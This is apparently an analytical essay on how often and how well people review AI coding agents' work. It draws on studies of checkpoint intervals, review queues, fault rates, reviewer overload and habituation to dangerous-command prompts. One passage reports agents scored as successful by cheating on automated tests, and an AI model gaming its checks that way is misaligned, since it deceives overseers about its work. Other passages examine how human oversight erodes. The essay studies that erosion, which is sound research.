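An agent's work therefore seems to need more frequent review when its reviewers are worse, but only if d stays the same as the number of reviews goes up and each review is a fresh chance to catch the error. Catch rates may fall as reviewers' load grows. A reviewer who doesn't know that yen have no cents will probably miss the billing agent's currency error at the second review for the same reason as at the first, so more frequent reviews by the same person would add work without catching it.

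A team could instead review more thoroughly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. In one version, the chance of detecting an error is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort spent checking and α is the worker's skill at it. Each extra minute therefore adds less than the one before. If three minutes of reading per agent-hour catch half of the billing faults, six minutes would catch 75%. The best interval between reviews would rise from 2.9 to 3.9 hours, while the total time spent on reviews and repairs would barely change, from 0.223 to 0.229 reviewer-hours per agent-hour. Avoiding repairs would save about as much time as the extra reading takes, before counting any harm to customers.

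Huang and colleagues also show why a reviewer may not choose the interval or the effort that suits the company. In their model, workers weigh their own benefits and effort when deciding whether to check, and these can differ from the employer's. A very small difference in skill can then move a perfectly rational worker from checking the AI's output to not checking it at all. In the billing project, a reviewer has a similar reason to prefer long episodes if a colleague repairs the spoilt work.

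### Waiting for the reviewer

The table's figure of 40 agent-hours holds only if the reviewer is busy for every minute of the six hours. In practice, finished episodes arrive at irregular times and wait while the reviewer reviews earlier ones.

The simplest queue model has one reviewer, episodes that finish at random times, and reviews of randomly varying length. If an average review takes S hours and reviews fill a fraction ρ (rho) of the reviewer's time, the average time from the end of an episode to the decision is

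S/(1 − ρ)

In the example, reviewing a five-hour episode takes half an hour. When reviews fill half of the reviewer's time, a decision comes an hour after the episode ends, on average. At 80% it takes 2.5 hours, at 90% five hours and at 95% ten hours. Backlogs last because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up after several episodes finish together.

Filling the last few percent of a reviewer's time therefore causes long delays. If full capacity is 40 agent-hours a day, going from 80% to 95% means covering 38 agent-hours instead of 32, but everyone waits four times as long. For the billing project, which takes the agent 40 hours, eight reviews would add 20 working hours of delay at 80% capacity and 80 hours at 95%.

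These figures are rough. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the average delay at 95% would be a little over five hours. If the reviewer also does the repairs, each job takes 45 minutes and all the delays grow by half. Agents waiting at a true checkpoint produce nothing new to review, so a company with only a few agents can't build up an endless queue.

Longer episodes reduce total waiting, because the agent waits once per review however much work the review covers. If a 2.5-hour delay costs the company as much as 15 minutes of a reviewer's time, the fixed cost *a* doubles and the best episode length rises from 5 to 7.1 hours. Many short episodes also take up more of the reviewer's time, which lengthens the queue. A team can avoid some of the cost of waiting by giving the agent unrelated work in the meantime, though the reviewer will then have more to read.

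### Estimating how often agents go wrong

A team can find a and b by timing its own reviews, but the fault rate λ is harder to measure. Tests of how agents perform on tasks of different lengths are a starting point for estimating it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% time horizon for each agent. This is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR gives agents software, machine-learning and security tasks, scores the results automatically and fits a curve of success against task length.

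The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a very simple rule could explain such curves. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Its success rate on a task of t hours is then

e^(−λt)

and the 50% time horizon works like a half-life. If an agent succeeds on half of seven-hour tasks, it should succeed on a quarter of 14-hour tasks. The fault rate is 0.69 divided by the half-life, so seven hours corresponds to the 0.1 faults per hour in the example. The rule also predicts that an agent reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% on tasks about one seventieth as long.

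The measured horizons of recent models are roughly this long, but very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Under Ord's rule and the example's costs, the best episode would contain 6.6 hours of human-equivalent work, ranging from 4.4 to 15 hours across that interval.

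Newer models have become too capable for the test to measure reliably. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take eight hours or more. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

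Estimates of the horizons also depend on the choice of statistics. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even an error that large would change the best episode length by only a factor of 1.5, and a team that used the wrong length would pay about 6% more.

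### Do faults arrive at a constant rate?

The bigger problem is that agents don't seem to fail at a constant rate. In August 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Ord's rule then predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25 minutes (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often than the rule predicts from its performance on long ones. Part of the gap may come from the curve METR fitted to get both figures, which has a different shape from Ord's.

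METR's results on individual tasks are stronger evidence that failure depends on the task. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If faults occurred at random and at the same rate on every task, repeated attempts at nearly all of these tasks would produce both successes and failures. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore seem to depend on the task, so an average fault rate (λ) can be too high for one project and far too low for another.

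Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. They let the data determine how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes a human, whereas METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, although a constant fault rate would produce 15 times as many faults in the longer ones. Above 30 minutes, it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A team choosing between three-hour and six-hour episodes should therefore ignore its agent's results on ten-minute tasks.

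OpenAI's records of its own research work show a similar pattern. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies 0.26 faults per hour if those tasks averaged three hours. OpenAI estimated a 35% success rate for tasks of four to eight hours, which implies only about 0.17 faults per hour if they averaged six. Agents may fail less often per hour on long tasks, or researchers may only hand over long tasks that they expect to go well. With the example's costs, these two rates give a best episode length of between 3.1 and 3.8 hours.

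Benchmarks probably understate the fault rate λ for ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. If λ were 33 times higher in practice, the best episode would be almost six times shorter.

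That comparison needs care because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from an index of many tests. Critics have also suggested that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, no agent could exceed 80% success even on very short work, and an agent's 80% horizon would be close to zero however rarely it made mistakes. A low 80% horizon may therefore be more a reason to choose better tasks than to shorten episodes.

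Automatic scoring can also hide faults. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the scored successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. An agent that passes a test by cheating is scored as faultless, although reviewers most need to catch this sort of work.

Human time also has to be converted into running time. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks the agents complete. An agent that works four times as fast as a human makes four times as many faults per running hour, which halves the best length. If each spoilt hour also contains four times as much work to repair, the best length falls to a quarter.

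A team can avoid most of these problems by estimating λ from its own records. If 20 five-hour episodes contained ten faults, including those found later, λ is about 0.1 per hour. Chance alone could easily put that estimate off by a third, but the calculated best episode length would then be off by only about a sixth.

### Where a fixed interval fails

More frequent reviews don't help with harm that is complete the moment it happens. Suppose the billing agent sometimes emails the wrong customers, and apologizing takes 20 reviewer-hours per incident. It takes 20 hours whether the next review comes in ten minutes or ten hours, so these incidents add to the total but don't change L*. Preventing them requires a permission prompt or a checkpoint just before the agent sends the email. A checkpoint there can also catch earlier faults, such as wrong totals, before they go out.

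Risk also varies with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If the two kinds of task were equally long, then under the constant-rate rule the fault rate would be about six times higher for the coding, and the best episode would be 2.4 times shorter. The harm from a fault varies too. A mistake in the billing project's table design affects every later episode, whereas a mistake in one report can be fixed by itself.

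One response is to use different reviews for different faults. Computer engineers similarly combine quick, local checkpoints with slower ones that survive worse failures. In *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing*, Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2017) worked out the best pattern of checkpoints for any number of levels. To a first approximation, the fraction of time lost is the sum, over the levels, of √(2 × error rate × time to take a checkpoint).

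The billing team could apply the same idea. Suppose the agent makes 0.08 obvious faults per hour, which a three-minute look at the totals would reveal, and 0.02 design faults per hour, which take 27 minutes to find. The best plan is a quick look every 2.5 hours and a thorough review every 15 hours. Excluding reading time, this takes 0.10 reviewer-hours per agent-hour. Doing both checks together takes at least 0.14, with a review about every seven hours.

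Faults also come in clusters. Young noted this pattern in computer failures in practice, and explained that people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. The same mistake is likely after a reviewer sends work back to an agent, so the next episode should probably be shorter than usual.

The formula also assumes that programs can stop at any moment. *Checkpointing à la Young/Daly*, an overview of the formula's uses and limits, explains that it was meant for such programs. Young already warned that if a job can save only at the end of a step, and steps vary in length, the calculated interval is a goal that operators won't always meet exactly.

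It also matters which step of the agent's work a review interrupts. If a time limit stops the billing agent halfway through changing how refunds are stored, tests may fail for reasons that would disappear after another hour of work, and the reviewer has to work out which problems are real. Suppose this doubles the fixed time needed for the review. Stopping at five hours then requires 0.20 reviewer-hours per agent-hour. Stopping after seven hours, when the change is finished, or after 3.5 hours, before it begins, requires 0.156, only about 4% above the ideal of 0.15. The billing team can therefore hold reviews when the table design is complete or when the totals from a trial copy are ready to compare, and use five hours only as a rough guide to the spacing.

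## What happens when agents produce more than people can review?

The five-hour schedule for the billing project assumes that a reviewer has time for every finished episode. When agents finish work faster than people can review it, a company can make the agents wait, add reviewers, spend less time on each review, or let some work through unreviewed. The best-documented company did some of each, but mostly turned to automated review. By the end, about a third of its code changes had no human reviewer.

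### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a twelve-month target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

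The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design to estimate how much of the increase came from AI. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer's start, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 to 26 pull requests a month after starting with AI, while colleagues who haven't started go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect is six minus two, or four pull requests a month. This works only if, without AI, the developer's output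 would have changed as much as the colleagues' did. Output was flat before developers started, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

By this method, a developer's output rose about 12% when they began using AI, and the increase grew with use to about 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that weren't clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time. How much AI contributed is therefore uncertain, but reviewers had more pull requests to review either way.

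### Where the reviews went

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half.

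The number of pull requests also grew, so the percentages alone don't show how much reviewing people did. If the starting figures hold for early 2025, people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold. In agent-episode terms, those unreviewed pull requests were still handoffs but no longer review checkpoints.

Delays grew too, as the queue model predicts when reviewers have little spare time. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first edit to merge. Waiting times then fell in early 2026, mainly because more work bypassed detailed human review. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 at the peak, and more than 73 in 2026.

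When people did review AI-written changes, they still scrutinized them. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, those the company labelled AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. This comparison can't show whether a given reviewer's attention fades over the months.

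The researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the week after an AI-authored change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Those authors seem to have been busier in general rather than just fixing more bugs.

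That is weaker evidence for skipping reviews than it may appear, because reverts and quick fixes count only the problems somebody noticed, and fewer people were looking. If the billing agent divided yen amounts by a hundred, neither measure would change until someone spotted the wrong bills. The measures also miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company may also have used its AI label mostly for safer changes.

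The evidence also comes from one company, whose unlimited tool budgets and many new projects make it unusually favourable. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. A company with mostly old code might gain less output and so put less strain on its reviewers.

Public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, seem to have moved in the opposite direction. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over 50% of merged agent-authored pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. But for 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer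 counts as an independent reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's work; otherwise it gets less. The same question applies to the billing project if the person who writes the agent's instructions also approves the result.

### What reviewers say about the extra work

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company. They also surveyed the company's developers in July and August 2026 and used 2,590 responses. Only about 9% of the people they emailed responded, so developers with strong feelings about code review may be overrepresented.

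Of those asked, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The interviews suggest two reasons for the shift. AI tools fix small errors before a person looks, which leaves reviewers more time for design. There is also too much code to read line by line, so they have to choose what to check.

Reviewers may also see designs later. More respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss a design with them less before submitting the code. An agent can try out a design so quickly that some teams skip the discussion and review the design and code together. If that happened in the billing project, the reviewer would first see the new tables at the checkpoint, when changing them would mean redoing five hours of agent work instead of editing a plan.

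Newman and colleagues asked how often reviewers met various problems, and whether each had become more or less common since authors began using AI:

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
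| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Written descriptions of changes have improved, presumably because AI writes many of them, but authors are less able to explain the changes themselves. One interviewee described asking authors about a choice and hearing that "AI just did this and I left it like that". A good description is now weaker evidence that its author understood the work.

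Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Reviewing left 56% more mentally drained, and 62% said it felt less like mentoring. Respondents who used AI for reviews didn't report less trouble keeping up, though most of them thought it made their reviews better and faster. This may be because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to use it.

The burden also seems to fall unevenly. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments or repeated old mistakes, whereas survey respondents reported both problems less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest the difference is partly because they chose interviewees who review a lot, some of them in old and complicated code. A company-wide average can therefore hide a few people who are close to their limit.

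Respondents also chose the two most helpful remedies from those they had used or seen:

- 27% chose having authors review their own work before submitting it.
- 26% chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended.
- 19% chose writing down knowledge about the code that experienced developers carry in their heads.
- 16% chose having managers encourage or reward reviewing.

Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review, although 31% had encountered it. Training and knowledge-sharing sessions got 10%, but only 12% had encountered them, so a simple ranking probably undervalues them. These are opinions, and the survey didn't measure whether any remedy helped reviewers catch more mistakes.

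The two most popular remedies shift work from the reviewer to the author. An agent can review its own work with little human time. Requiring a person to read the agent's work before passing it to a colleague moves the reading to that person, who may do it faster because they know what they asked for.

### Who pays for the review

In open-source projects, strangers can submit changes, and maintainers have to decide whether to accept them. AI makes changes much easier to write but not much easier to judge. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), one respondent objected to changes that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour.

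The researchers surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. They recruited mainly through open-source projects but also through LinkedIn, so the answers don't describe open source alone. Since AI-authored pull requests became common, 77.8% reported an increase in the number they needed to review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem, and another third considered them a minor one.

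Few respondents rejected AI-written work outright. Instead, most set conditions before they would start reading:

- 66.5% wanted the tests to pass first.
- 56.9% wanted a clear description or statement of intent.
- 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.
- 19.2% said they used the same criteria whoever or whatever wrote the code.

Passing the tests was often not enough for respondents to accept a revision that claimed to reorganise code without changing what it did. If a person had written the revision and the tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept it without further explanation, compared with 19.7% if AI had written it. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

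Respondents mostly looked for signs that a person had thought about the change. When judging newcomers' AI-authored work, 82.4% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback, while 23.4% did so for an active GitHub profile. Some proposed limiting how many AI-authored pull requests a contributor can have open at once. This would keep the review queue short, while better descriptions only make each review faster.

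Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a change looks finished but its purpose, testing or ownership is unclear. A company pays both the author and the reviewer, so in principle it can weigh ten minutes of the author's time saved against an hour of the reviewer's time spent. But a target that counts only merged pull requests, like the one at the company that He and colleagues studied, doesn't count the reviewer's time.

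### Why skipping a check can pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, human checking becomes the limit on what the economy can safely use. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is

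w × t / S

where w is the reviewer's pay per hour, t is the time until it becomes clear whether the output was right, and S is the reviewer's relevant experience. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it. A company uses an agent when the agent costs less than a person, and verifies the result when that costs less than B, the most it will pay for safety.

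Suppose a trial run takes three hours to show whether a change to the billing system is right, and verification costs the reviewer's pay for those hours divided by their experience score. With a reviewer who earns $80 an hour and has a score of 1, verification costs $240. With a reviewer who earns $120 an hour and has a score of 2, it costs $180. But if demand for experts raises the second reviewer's pay to $180 an hour, the cost rises to $270, and the expert is no longer cheaper.

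Suppose there is a 10% chance that the change contains a fault that would do $5,000 of damage, of which the company would bear $2,000 and its customers the rest. A perfect check is then worth $200 to the company, so B is $200. The company would pay for the $180 reviewer but not for the $240 one. Yet the check is worth $500 to the company and its customers together, more than twice what the $240 reviewer costs. If no cheaper reviewer is available, the company saves money by releasing the change unchecked, and its customers carry most of the risk.

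Catalini and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as agents take on more work that is cheap to automate but expensive to verify. Among other remedies, they propose legal liability that makes companies bear the full cost of failures. In the example, this would raise B to $500, and the company would hire either reviewer.

The formula is crude when results take a long time to appear. It would count a design fault that shows up after a year as a year of an expert's pay, though nobody spends a year watching for it. Catalini and colleagues defend counting the whole period because the expert is answerable for the undetected error throughout, but this reasoning may suit an investor better than a code reviewer.

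The evidence from He and colleagues partly fits the theory. As predicted, human review didn't keep pace with output. But the agents' work became more expensive, not less. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That is probably still much less than the cost of an hour of a reviewer's time. The theory also predicts hidden damage from unchecked work, which is hard to test with measures that count only visible failures.

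The number of capable reviewers may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues point out that people become experts partly by doing routine work, much of which agents are taking over. The loss of mentoring that Newman's respondents described could reduce the number further, though this effect would take years to show.

### When a worker decides not to check

Workers, like the company, may find that checking isn't worth the effort. Huang and colleagues, whose model of a worker's checking effort was discussed with episode length, also worked out when a worker would do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking.

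In the main example, a worker gains 8 points for success and loses 6 for failure, a difference of 14. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time, so working by hand is worth an extra 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points. A worker who is bad at spotting AI errors will do the task by hand if the effort, measured in points, is less than 1.4, and will otherwise delegate it without checking. If the effort rises from 1.39 to 1.41, the success rate drops from 75% to 65%.

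Better AI can make this worse. If the AI succeeded only 60% of the time, working by hand would be worth an extra 2.1 points, and a worker who counts the effort as a loss of 1.8 points would do it. When the AI improves to 65%, the advantage shrinks to 1.4 points and the same worker delegates, so the worker's success rate falls from 75% to 65%.

These sudden changes happen when a worker stops doing the task by hand. Among workers who already delegate, the change is more gradual. A slightly more skilled worker may start checking where a less skilled one doesn't, but will put very little effort into it at first.

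Huang and colleagues illustrated the model with data on one clinician's diagnoses for 38 patients. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. With AI help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14. The two-case difference could easily be chance, but the example shows how a reasonable person might accept slightly worse results to save a lot of time.

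An employer that wants more checking can reward the checking itself. In the model, this makes more workers check, provided the employer can observe how carefully they do it. An approval click would be a poor basis for the reward because it doesn't show how carefully the worker checked.

### Should people still review code?

Some companies have decided that people shouldn't review what agents produce. Newman and colleagues write that agents develop some software with little or no human involvement at OpenAI and at StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems. StrongDM's rules for its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

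The case for banning human review is that it has become the bottleneck that keeps companies from benefiting fully from AI. Agarwal and colleagues describe proposals to replace it with separate AI reviewers or with agents that check their own work as they go. Newman and colleagues cite a researcher who argues that agents now make human inspection of code unnecessary. He and colleagues studied a company where the revert rate stayed flat, which gives this view some support. But people there still reviewed about two thirds of pull requests, so the company never tested a complete ban.

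On the other side, Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, and Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used Linux operating system. Both require human review of every pull request, for security and so that a person is responsible for the code.

Reviewing also teaches people how their software works. One of Newman's interviewees hesitated to automate review fully because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Even if an automated reviewer caught every fault in the billing system, when the refund rules changed the company could have nobody who knew how the system handled refunds.

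Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement, which can mean much less than having a second person read every line.

The two sides disagree partly about what review is for. If its only purpose is to find faults, a company could settle the disagreement by comparing the number and cost of serious faults that escape with and without human reviewers. If review must also ensure that somebody understands the code and is responsible for it, that comparison wouldn't be enough.

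A company that runs its own agents can choose their instructions and tests, and can usually repair its product quickly. Debian takes contributions from people whose tools it doesn't control and distributes the result to users around the world. Because of these differences, a rule that suits one may be reckless or wasteful for the other.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can go ahead without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer look at. Otherwise, busy reviewers make that decision one change at a time, and nobody sees how much code goes unreviewed overall. The billing team might let automated checks approve new wording in a report but require a person to review the table design and the final switch.

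## How much do reviewers catch, and why does it fall?

Human review of an agent's work only helps if the reviewer notices the faults. The catch rate is the share of faulty or dangerous items that reviewers stop. In two recent experiments, people refused 14% of dangerous commands and fixed 39% of hidden faults in finished code. Researchers can measure a catch rate only if they know where the faults are. Nobody knows this in ordinary work, so most records of real reviews show only how often people approved.

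### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran the larger experiment and published it in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

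About 17% of testers refused a dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The decline is also the smaller part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

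The testers had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do real damage in a study environment. An engineer with access to the live billing database would probably be more careful. But people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also used the result to argue for making automatic approval Claude Code's default, since the model that now checks actions had blocked 89% of the same commands.

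The testers also had only one line of text to judge, while the billing reviewer has the finished tables, the test results and perhaps half an hour. So we can't use the 13.6% to estimate how much a checkpoint catches.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The 39% isn't a catch rate, because a user may reject a plan that contains no mistake after realising that they wanted something else. Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

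### Hidden faults in finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a review checkpoint. Thirty-six people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, were asked to build six small functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a fault that the checks didn't detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and make changes before handing the function over.

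Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. When participants missed a fault, they usually didn't suspect it. In 79% of those cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They were not typing for 62% of the time on the tasks they fixed and 43% on those they missed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged its reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could easily reward those who miss more faults.

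The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. In between, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. Learning about their misses probably helped, although participants had also had more practice by then. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, so they couldn't learn from earlier misses.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but those 11 tasks came from just six people.

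Catch rates at a real checkpoint could well be lower. Two thirds of the tasks in this study began with faulty code, so participants soon had reason to expect faults. They also spent six to eleven minutes on one small function, while the billing reviewer has about half an hour for five hours of agent work. Even a catch rate of 39% would cut the best episode length in the billing example from 5 hours to 2.5, if we generously assume that every review is a fresh chance to notice the fault.

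### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed reviewers on GitHub for about seven months of 2025. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests, 11,429 reviews in total, in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts:

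| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Most of the remaining reviews contained comments without a decision, so the low approval rates don't mean people rejected most of the work. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

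Reviewers became more lenient toward agents' work but not toward people's. Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-authored pull requests from the same projects for comparison. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work 30.7% of the time and people's work 37.8% of the time. By June, they approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often than people's, partly because approval of people's work had fallen to 29.1%. These are monthly totals for the whole group, so they don't show whether individual reviewers changed their minds.

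Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good. They may have had too much to review, since the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit combined with a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. In their view, a reviewer with good reason to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely.

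More approvals and fewer comments are weaker evidence of declining attention than they seem, because reviewers mostly comment when they want something changed. If the code got better, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would still approve more of it and comment less. The workload explanation also has a problem, because reviews that came after a longer wait were not clearly more likely to end in approval.

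The agents may well have improved, since all four of the main ones received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues point out that the median size of the pull requests stayed the same, but size is weak evidence of whether code is correct. They also found that approval was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, which seems to count against a general improvement in the agents. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

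Reviewers themselves may also have improved the work. On GitHub, the person who reviews an agent's pull request is often the developer who started the agent. With practice, that developer will pick more suitable tasks and write clearer instructions, so the agent's code should improve. Approval rates would then rise for agents' pull requests but not for people's, even if reviewers were as attentive as before.

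Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Their study is good evidence that reviewers approved more and wrote less, but it can't establish that they caught fewer problems.

### Why approval rates can't tell trust from rubber-stamping

When faults are rare, a good reviewer approves nearly everything. Suppose that four people each review 1,000 pieces of agent work, ten of which are faulty:

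| Reviewer | Faulty items stopped | Sound items sent back | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Careful | 9 | 11 | 98% | 90% |
| Objects only to style | 0 | 20 | 98% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The careful reviewer and the one who objects only to style have the same approval rate, although the first stops nearly every fault and the second stops none. The perfect reviewer's rate is higher than both, so a manager who worried about high approval rates would have the most reason to question that reviewer. The rise that Yu and colleagues found, like Claude Code's 97%, could therefore reflect either careful reading or reflexive clicking.

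Trust is justified when a reviewer relaxes about as much as the evidence supports. The dangerous-command experiment allows a rough check. Suppose a user thinks the rate of dangerous commands is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, so the average risk is 0.55% per command. The user then sees 50 harmless commands in a row. The chance of that is 61% at the higher rate (0.99⁵⁰) and 95% at the lower one (0.999⁵⁰). The lower rate is now more likely, but the average risk has fallen only to 0.45%.

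That is a drop of about a fifth, whereas the testers' refusals fell by about 70%. A small drop in risk can lead a rational person to stop checking, as in the model of delegation discussed earlier, but 50 harmless commands are a weak reason to stop.

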